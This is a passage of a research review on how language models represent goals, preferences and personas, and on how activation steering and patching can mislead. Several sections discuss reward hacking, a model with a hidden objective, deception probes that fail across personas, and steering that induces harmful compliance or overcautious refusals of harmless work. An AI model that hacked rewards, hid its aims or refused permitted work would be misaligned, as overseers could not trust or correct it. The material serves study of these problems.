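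A standing goal might also be stored in the weights, where a search of activations could miss it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of weight change early and late in training. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run where the model stayed honest and roughly 0.2 lower in one where it learned to hack its reward. The weights changed differently in the two runs, but this difference doesn't identify a goal in either.

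Researchers could adapt the test that separates goals from habits in rats by telling a trained model that a different action now earns the reward. They could then check whether the model switches at once and whether the hacking direction also causes the new action. Anthropic's model with a hidden objective came close to passing the behavioural half of this test, since it exploited scoring errors it had encountered only in written descriptions. The studies of hacking directions did not include this test.

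### Goals and next-step choices

Sorting the cases by what each edit would replace shows how few of them concern goals.

| Case | What the edit targets | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | The operation to perform on a word | Next-step choice |
| Tool vector | The next tool to call | Next-step choice |
| Vector for a move in the maze | The next move | Next-step choice, which steering did not control |
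| Cheese channels, target square | Where the target is | Information that a goal would use |
| Rhyme at the line break in Gemma 3 27B | A line ending several words ahead | A brief goal, if it also guides the words in between |
| Robot instruction vector | The task for a whole attempt | A goal, or the choice of a practised routine |
| Reward-hacking direction | How the model gets a high score | A trait or habit |

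Only the rhyme and the robot's task are plausible goals in the defined sense, and the robot's task is the more plausible because it lasts longer and requires many different movements. Even so, the edit replaced a task that the prompt had just supplied, and typing a different instruction would have achieved the same result. The more important goals for AI safety are those that a model acquired in training and would pursue regardless of the prompt, and none of these edits has replaced one. Directions that track a model's preferences across many different choices may be a better place to look for such goals.

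Putting an obstacle in the steered robot's path would help to show what the vector does. If the robot found a new way around the obstacle to complete the substituted task, the vector would be setting an outcome for the model to reach. If the robot repeated the usual movements and got stuck, the vector would only be selecting a routine.

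## Do preferences and personas keep the same representation across contexts?

Gemma 3 27B has a direction in its activations that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose, and steering along it can reverse almost all of these choices. The direction also works when the model plays characters with very different tastes, so it seems to represent what the current character wants. There is much less evidence that characters share a representation in other models or after other kinds of training.

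### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let them choose which one to do. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility μ for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict utilities from the activation x at the token that ends the user's message:

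μ̂ = w · x + b

They call w the preference vector.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Leaving a whole topic out of the training data lowered these correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. Because a probe could do fairly well just by recognising subjects the model tends to like, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on text embeddings, which a separate model computes from a task's wording. That probe was less accurate. The preference vector also tracked changes in preference when the task stayed the same. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt changed the scores of tasks about cheese, and across many such prompts these changes correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices.

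To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. Increasing the strength from −6 to +6 per cent of an activation's typical length raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect. They chose this range after seeing the results, but that could hardly explain so large an effect. Steering only one task changed the probability about half as much.

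A preference between two tasks isn't a goal in Abel and Ho's sense, because the model chooses once without having to work out how to reach an outcome. But the preference vector applies to almost any pair of tasks, whereas a tool vector promotes one tool and a function vector specifies one operation. A system that pursued goals would need a common measure like this to compare its options.

The choice itself seems to reach the end of the user's message a few layers later. Gilg and colleagues presented the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation at the end of the message into the original run. Patching any one layer from 28 to 34 in this way reversed the choice more than half the time. In a further test, the patch reversed about 84 per cent of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, and still about 31 per cent when the patched prompt contained two unrelated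 ones. So this activation partly encodes the position of the chosen task, such as "the second task", and not only which task was chosen.

### One vector, seven characters

Gilg and colleagues repeated the measurements while Gemma played six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and an "evil" sadist called Damien Kross. If the Assistant's probe tracked only the Assistant's preferences, its scores should correlate with another character's preferences about as well as the Assistant's own preferences do. For the evil persona, that baseline correlation is −0.146, but the probe's scores correlated with the persona's preferences at +0.243. Probes trained on any of the seven characters beat the corresponding baseline on each of the others.

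A correlation of 0.243 still accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance in the evil persona's preferences, and the average correlation across all pairs of characters was about 0.44. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer to new characters from 0.49 to 0.71. The characters therefore share some of the representation, but part of it is specific to each character. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", but the later text claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

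Steering gave more uniform results. Steering with the Assistant's vector raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across the six characters, and the smallest change for any character was 0.81. Strong enough steering can determine a choice even if the vector normally contributes only a little to it, so these results don't show that the vector accounts for nearly all of each character's preferences.

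### A direction whose meaning depends on the speaker

The preference vector can score the same text differently depending on who is speaking. Gilg and colleagues wrote harmful and benign replies into the conversation and read the probe at the end of each. Under the Assistant, harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than benign ones, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 higher. With the probe trained on text embeddings, the gap narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. Truth followed a similar pattern. Under the Assistant, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, but under a persona who lied compulsively they scored 1.84 below. The reversal for harm was less robust, since it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In the other cases the gap shrank towards zero.

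Steering in open conversation also affected characters differently. The evil persona's average evilness rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at 1.02, close to the bottom of the scale. Strong positive steering instead made the Assistant assert preferences and turn away work it considered beneath it, and strong negative steering made it refuse harmless requests because of safety problems it had made up. A researcher who tested only the evil persona might have concluded that the vector represented evil.

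The preference vector resembles the signal in the thermostat with a set point that turns on when the room is too cold. Forcing that signal on starts the heater whatever temperature the owner has chosen, but the signal doesn't contain the chosen temperature. The preference vector likewise seems to carry the result of comparing a task with what the current character likes. If so, preference and persona are partly separable. Researchers can change a character's choice without changing the character, but changing the character also changes which tasks score highly. Finding the preference vector doesn't reveal where the model stores the likes and dislikes themselves.

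This also creates a problem for monitoring, because researchers usually train a deception probe on examples from one character, often the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues warn that such a probe may fail when another character is deceiving. The vector also affects more than harmless choices between tasks, since steering along it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent.

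### Preference or obedience?

A sceptic could say that the vector tracks compliance with the persona prompt. Doing a harmful task complies with an instruction to be evil, so harmful tasks would score highly under that prompt, and steering towards compliance would make the evil persona more evil. The Assistant has no persona prompt to comply with, which would explain why the same steering doesn't make it evil.

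Gilg and colleagues reply that they could make the evil persona choose a benign task by steering that task's tokens. If the vector increased obedience in general, it should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task whichever task's tokens they steered. This result rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the vector might still mark an individual task as the one that fits the instructions. Adding the vector to a benign task's tokens would then make even the evil persona choose that task.

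Gilg and colleagues' results without a persona prompt are better evidence against that version. They applied a probe trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters, and it beat the baseline on all of them. For a character trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.25. The probe also tracked the model's choices when a prompt gave the model conflicting tastes without specifying which should take priority. For example, the prompt gave it a love of mathematics and a hatred of cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. Gilg and colleagues accept that some explanations involving instructions remain possible, and that steering may simply make one task more noticeable.

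### Where the shared vector fails

The clearest failure of transfer was in Qwen, which Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned into a sadist. When they applied the Assistant's probe to the sadist's activations, its predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist did little better on the Assistant's (0.05). Each probe worked well on its own character (0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist). Fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure, because the Assistant's probe did transfer to fine-tuned characters in Llama. Qwen, the larger model, may represent its characters' preferences more separately, or this training may have changed the representation more.

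Steering also failed in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there than in Gemma. It moved the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at comparable strengths. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering did little better. The evidence in Qwen therefore suggests where preferences are represented, but doesn't show that changing that representation is enough to change choices. Gilg and colleagues note that steering along a single direction tends to work less well in models like Qwen3.5-122B, which send each token through only some of their components.

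Even in Gemma, the model can choose without the preference vector. When the researchers removed it from every token, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction left only 75 to 97 per cent unchanged, so the preference vector mattered less to these choices than a random direction did. The researchers suggest that the model computes its choice along many other directions, and that removing a random direction disturbs some of them. Other directions do carry similar information, because a second probe, trained after the preference vector was removed, predicted the preferences of prompted characters almost as well as the first (a median correlation of 0.55, against 0.58).

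### Is there one agent behind the characters?

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is one of many characters that a network can simulate, and each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Training the network to give a certain reply to a request makes the Assistant more like a character who would reply that way. This would explain why asking for insecure code during training prevents emergent misalignment, because writing it on request suggests obedience rather than malice.

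The rival view is that a single agent, which supporters call a shoggoth after a monster in horror fiction, plays all the characters. On this view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the opposite extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe positions in between, in which a simple mechanism chooses among characters. For example, if a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switches, the system misleads the user although no character is lying, so a search for a dishonest persona would find nothing.

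One experiment shows the Assistant's preferences affecting text that the Assistant doesn't write. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote that the coin landed heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome that Claude would prefer, while the base model usually chose the two outcomes about equally often.

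This behavior is consistent with either a shoggoth that has the Assistant's preferences or an operating system in which the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network generates. Marks and colleagues remain undecided, but outside chats they usually see no more signs of coherent goals in post-trained models than in base models, which is evidence against the strongest shoggoth views.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences persist beneath the other characters a model plays. They trained a probe on one character, applied it to another and checked whose preferences its errors resembled. After they controlled for the second character's real preferences, the probe's scores correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they controlled for both characters, the Assistant's preferences had no special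 influence, and the mathematician's matched the remaining variation in the scores slightly better than the Assistant's did.

This is good evidence against one version of the rival picture, in which the Assistant is playing every character. It provides little evidence about a shoggoth as Marks and colleagues describe it, since that agent would not have a human-like character and need not share the Assistant's preferences. If its aims were unrelated to ordinary chatbot tasks, choices between those tasks would not reveal them.

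### An offset between prompted and unprompted sycophancy

A probe can fail in a new context even when the distinction it detects is still there. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used system prompts to give Gemma 2 9B three motives for agreeing with people: warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but a linear probe identified the motive perfectly from the activations. They then left out the system prompts and wrote 60 scenarios in which the situation, such as a hostile colleague or a chance of promotion, supplied the motive.

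At layer 22, the original probe identified the motive in only 45 per cent of these scenarios, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The system prompts had shifted all the activations by roughly the same amount, whatever the motive:

δ = (mean activation with persona prompts) − (mean activation without them)

If a probe's dividing line is at 10 and removing the prompt lowers every activation by 6, nearly all of the activations will fall on the same side of the line. Jain and colleagues corrected for this by standardising the two sets of activations separately, so that each had a mean of zero and the same spread, and accuracy rose to 81.7 per cent.

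This suggests that part of the representation survives the change of context, although only the best of six layers reached 81.7 per cent, and the others reached 45 to 65 per cent. The correction also requires several examples from the new context, which someone monitoring a single conversation may not have. Each motive also appeared in its own kind of situation, so the probe may be detecting something in the text, such as an angry colleague, rather than the model's reason for agreeing. Steering with the corrected directions in the new scenarios would help settle this.

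### Persona effects in other models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied persona prompts that describe kinds of people, and measured models' answers rather than their activations. For each of 57 attributes, such as gender or risk tolerance, they measured how much changing the attribute shifted a model's log odds between two answers. They tested seven pairs of models, each a base model and a further-trained version of it.

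The simplest prediction is that training multiplies every attribute's effect in the base model by the same number, or gain. In OLMo-3, using a separate gain for each combination of attribute and question type predicted answers to new questions better. The separate gains accounted for a further 3.1 per cent of the total squared size of the effects, a modest but reliable improvement. Training strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

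These patterns did not carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the gains from one model to suit another and tested all 42 combinations. In 40 of them, the borrowed gains predicted worse than a single multiplier. A more flexible method of borrowing made predictions neither significantly worse nor significantly better. A persona prompt's measured effects can therefore be predictable within one model but are a poor guide to its effects in another. This doesn't show that the models represent the attributes differently, because the same representation could affect answers differently in each model.

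Rewording the prompts often caused the same problem within a model. Gains before and after rewording had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average gain, so most of the apparent agreement came from what all the attributes had in common.

### Training that stays in its context

Some trained behaviours stay in the context where the model learned them, while others spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cite a case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a prompt for a nerdy persona, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations. They propose that a default persona influences the model in every context, while other personas are local to particular prompts. If so, changes to the default persona should spread widely, while training that changes a local one should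 affect behaviour only under its prompts.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and reward hacking, under 15 different system prompts. That gave 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrow each behaviour was as

Δ = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

For example, after goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0 per cent of replies under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others, a difference (Δ) of 16.6 points. The behaviour tended to be narrower when the prompt had moved the model's average activation further from its default before any fine-tuning, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

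They then located the difference by activation patching. In each fine-tuned model, they replaced activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same input. Patching the system prompt's tokens removed more of a narrow behaviour than patching the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, which are the same in every context. The reverse was true for broad behaviours. The original model's activations also identify the system prompt, so narrow training seems to have changed how the model processes that prompt. The evidence doesn't show that the shared tokens hold a default persona, since they could carry any habit that applies in every conversation.

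In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues moved a local persona closer to the default before training the behaviour. They did this by training the model to reply under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it normally would under a different prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, how narrow the later behaviours were.

| Replies learned first | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
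|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Training on the default replies broadened all three behaviours the most, as the hypothesis predicts. But goblin mentions stayed narrow even when the distance was almost zero, so distance can't fully explain the results. Training on default replies under the Playful Mentor prompt also teaches the model to ignore that prompt, which could make the effects of later training spread whether or not there is a default persona.

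When Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to Qwen's replies under the default prompt, the model still mentioned goblins in 61.0 per cent of replies under the training prompt, but in only 4.5 per cent under other prompts. A similar penalty during reinforcement learning cut reward hacking from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, even under the training prompt. In that case, the penalty seems to have kept the model from learning the behaviour at all.

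Developers face the same problem when they want a behaviour to spread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general observation, not a controlled test, but Anthropic has reported experiments that fit it. Training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a safety test reduced bad behaviour on that test, but not on separate audits. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, improved behaviour more widely. One explanation, based on the persona selection model, is that the documents and stories describe what kind of character the Assistant is, while the dilemmas may show only what it does in one kind of situation.

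## Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

A researcher can edit a model's activations, get the behaviour she predicted, and still be wrong about how the model normally produces it. The edit may activate a pathway that the model wasn't using, make one part of the model seem to contribute more than it does, or put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Most research on these problems uses simple tasks, such as choosing a name or a verb form, but claims about personas and goals rely on the same kinds of edit.

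### Waking a dormant pathway

A patch along one direction can change a model's output only if the source and base activations differ along that direction and later layers respond to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can meet both conditions by mixing two unrelated directions that each meet only one.

Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

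y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden neurons hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Suppose a researcher instead patches along an equal mix of the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the third neuron still holds 1. The patch has used a difference in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one, which no input ever does.

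Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, whose name the model has to supply. To look for a record of which name came first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the effect of patching it. In one MLP, patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. The direction's effect fell to 13.5 per cent when they kept only the part that can affect the MLP's output. Such mixtures are easy to find in an MLP, because GPT-2's MLPs compress 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later layers. The researchers found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random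 ones.

A direction that DAS learned in the residual stream did better, reducing the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average. After a similar test, the reduction was still 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update to a token position has to pass through.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third neuron in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input. The output depends only on the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of that neuron's direction, and patching with this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a good explanation fails the test. If this part is first rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction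 then passes too, so the test can't separate the two in this network. The network has a single output, which depends on only one direction. The output of GPT-2's MLP depends on hundreds, which makes the test more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is significant. Wu and colleagues add that a well-supported case would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Atticus Geiger is an author of both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

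Which side is right depends on what the researcher is claiming. Patching a dormant pathway does change the model's behaviour, which is enough for someone who wants only that. It doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the pathway, which was inactive until the patch. The MLP might instead contain two active signals that cancel each other, which a whole-state patch would miss, but Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common.

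Persona vectors are less prone to this problem than directions learned with DAS because they are computed by subtracting the mean of one set of activations from the mean of another. A dormant direction has about the same value in both sets, so the difference should contain almost none of it.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Learned directions often change a model's output more than copying the entire activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of intervention methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that this higher score is not necessarily evidence that DAS has isolated the concept from irrelevant or conflicting information.

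Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that the output is treated as responding in a straight line, patching along a direction d of length one changes the output by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole space, the effects of patching each one add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions combined push the output the opposite way.

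Take w = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1).

| Patch | Change in the activation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Strongest single direction | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |

Patching only the first coordinate has twice the effect of patching both, entirely because it leaves out the second coordinate, which would have cancelled half of that effect. If the output were the model's preference for a flattering answer, a researcher might conclude from the larger effect that the first coordinate was a purer representation of flattery, even though the flattering prompt changes both coordinates together, with a joint effect of 1.

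The strongest direction lies halfway between w and Δ, and its effect is ½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Its effect exceeds that of the whole by more when the two vectors are closer to perpendicular. In the three-neuron network the angle is the same as here, about 72 degrees, so the strongest direction there also has 2.08 times the effect of the whole. The misleading direction has exactly the effect of the whole, so the size of its effect alone would not reveal that it is misleading.

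Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole activation in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first intervened on the last layer's output at the last token, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

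The training objective explains most of the overshoot. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of the new answer, so training pushes the effect beyond what the source prompt itself would produce. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead penalised the squared distance from the full effect, starting from the same initial directions, DAS typically finished within about 3 per cent of it. Testing on held-out prompts does not reliably guard against overshoot. In a task with two names, the cross-entropy direction still overshot in all 13 cases with new sentence templates, although in some other tasks the overshoot disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently.

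In earlier layers, learned directions can mislead researchers about where the model performs a computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a short film review containing the words "I cherished it" and measured its preference between "great" and "terrible". At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole activation from a negative or positive counterpart had 9 per cent of the effect of switching the review, while intervening along the learned direction had 86 per cent. When they held the later attention patterns fixed, 89 per cent of the learned direction's effect disappeared, so it had worked mainly by changing where later tokens attended.

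Across six small models, distributed alignment search (DAS) had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output, usually by a small amount, even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. All these sites were in the residual stream, so limiting the search to the residual stream doesn't prevent the problem. Training DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site removed most of the excess effect.

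Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and in combination with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and treat anything above one as a result of how the method chose its direction.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, don't count the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that site.

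They also recommend holding attention fixed to measure how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. It measures the size of an effect but can't show whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated would also count as inflated, because its effect is 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation.

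In these tests, a plain difference of means had about the same effect as the whole activation, which is reassuring for persona vectors computed this way. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches in base models, and their numbers don't carry over to steering a chat assistant. Persona vectors can also be trained, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares the two kinds at the same level of coherence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means reached an average trait score of 49.8, and trained vectors reached 87.7 to 89.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, the trained vectors did slightly worse than the difference of means. Trained vectors are therefore better tools for steering Llama 3.1 8B, but this doesn't show that they are closer to the model's own representation of the trait.

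In *Steering at the Source*, steering three attention heads produced more humour than steering the layer's whole attention output. Steering the other heads as well may have reduced the humour or damaged the text sooner. In either case, the result would not show that the model normally produces humour through those three heads.

### Activations outside the normal range

Even an edit of ordinary size can put a model in a state that it never reaches without intervention. If a model's activations never fall outside a circle of radius 1, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such departures with three common methods: patching with a difference of means, rebuilding activations from a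 feature dictionary, and a version of DAS.

A departure from ordinary activations is harmless if it lies only along directions that don't affect what later layers compute. Other departures activate a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs do not, and Grant and colleagues call these pernicious.

Their example of a pernicious departure uses a difference of means, the method behind most persona vectors. A small network classifies an input as A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes

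u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third downstream unit is inactive for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, as intended, but only because the third downstream unit has become active (at 0.5). Adding the same vector to the second B activation also produces A, but through a unit that real A inputs use. The same vector can therefore work for the right reason on one input and for the wrong reason on another.

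A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network so that the same edit gave the intended answer in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. They could reduce departures from the normal range by adding a penalty to DAS, but had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested possible ways to tell whether an intervention succeeded for the wrong reason, using cases where the answer was known. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway activates only when its input exceeds the highest value found on any of the test prompts, so it doesn't affect the model's normal answers to them. After an intervention succeeded, they turned the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention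 had succeeded for the wrong reason.

An edited activation's distance from natural activations did not work as a warning sign that an intervention had succeeded for the wrong reason. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", distance from the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 as a detection method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger the pathway.

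A test on later layers did better. Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A refinement that also accounted for combinations raised most of these scores but still failed in Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

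The planted pathways also show how strongly training an intervention to produce an effect favours shortcuts. On the pronoun task, DAS was trained on models whose pathways pushed neurons outside their range, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5 per cent and lowered the success rate only moderately.

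In unmodified models, the test found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful whole-state patches, difference-of-means edits and ordinary DAS patches depended heavily on neurons outside their range, even though some of the difference-of-means edits were up to five times the natural size. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement, where the test flagged about 30 per cent of DAS successes when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions at the site. These results are only partly reassuring, because the test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the planted successes that pushed neurons out of range but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used unnatural combinations.

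### How much steering is too much?

Persona steering requires a model to write coherent text rather than choose between two words, and strong steering visibly damages that text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports steering Qwen3.5-27B with difference-of-means vectors at 16 layers while it answered 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, every reply was coherent, but only one was harmful. Only 63 replies were coherent at strength 3, and only four at strength 5. So a low rate of misaligned replies can mean either that the steering was too weak or that the model could no longer write coherently.

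*Steering at the Source* found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B fell sooner and more steeply when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. We would expect this if suppression moves the model towards its usual neutral state and amplification moves it into unfamiliar states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers the same explanation as a hypothesis, suggesting that later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this explanation into a mathematical model, but it isn't separate evidence because it assumes that larger pushes move activations further from their normal range.

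Coherent text doesn't rule out a hidden pathway either. The pathways Liu and Chen planted produced the expected answers, often from activations that looked normal.

### Which persona and goal results are exposed?

The main experiments on personas and goals differ in how researchers chose what to edit, how large the edit was and what they compared it with.

| Result | Basis for choosing the edit | Size of the edit | Comparison |
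|---|---|---|---|
| Personality vectors | Difference of means | Up to twice the vector | Opposite push |
| Capping on the Assistant Axis | Difference of means | Back to a common value | A similar direction |
| Toxic persona latent in GPT-4o | Steering effect | As strong as coherence allowed | Other latents |
| Persona subspace in untouched Qwen | Contrasting prompts | As strong as coherence allowed | Random vector |
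| Heads in misaligned Qwen models | Effect on a misalignment direction | The original model's output | Random sets of heads |
| Preference vector in Gemma 3 27B | Prediction of choices | At most 6 per cent of an activation's length | Random direction |
| Rhyme in Gemma 3 27B | Position in the text | Whole activation from another run | Other models and positions |
| Robot's task | Difference between instructions | The average difference | Whole-state patch |

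None of these results depends on a direction trained with DAS, so the overshoot that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured is not a direct objection to any of them. The toxic persona latent is the most open to a similar objection, because OpenAI's researchers selected it for its steering effect, and selecting for effect favours hidden pathways for the same reason that training for effect does. This objection doesn't apply to the finding that the latent's activation rises after harmful fine-tuning.

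Steering with the personality vectors and the persona subspace is more likely to produce unnatural activations, since the largest effects came from strong steering. For the persona subspace, the random-vector control and the coherent replies rule out general damage as the explanation, but not a specific hidden pathway. The risk is lower for capping on the Assistant Axis, but a capped activation may still be unusual because it combines a common value on one component with everything else the conversation has produced.

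The head replacements in misaligned models have a similar weakness. The replaced heads' outputs came from the original model and the rest of the computation came from the fine-tuned one, so neither model would produce that mixture alone. Replacing random sets of heads created the same kind of mixture but reduced misalignment less, so the mixture is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Missing controls matter most where a damaged model could produce the same outcome, as when Li and colleagues removed an insecure-code direction from a medical model. A random disturbance is much less likely to make a robot put a bowl on the stove when the instruction was for another task. The robot result also agrees with the result of whole-state patching at the same words, so it passes the main part of Tanyel and Ayvaz's check. This doesn't show whether the edit sets a goal or selects a practised routine.

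Researchers could adapt Liu and Chen's test to personas. They would use a system prompt to make a model play a villain and record the range of each later neuron's activation, then steer the model towards the same villain while keeping those neurons within their recorded ranges. If the model no longer played the villain, the steering probably worked through activity that the prompted villain doesn't need. If it still did, that would rule out a hidden pathway that depends on pushing individual neurons outside those ranges, but not one that depends on an unnatural combination of activations within them.

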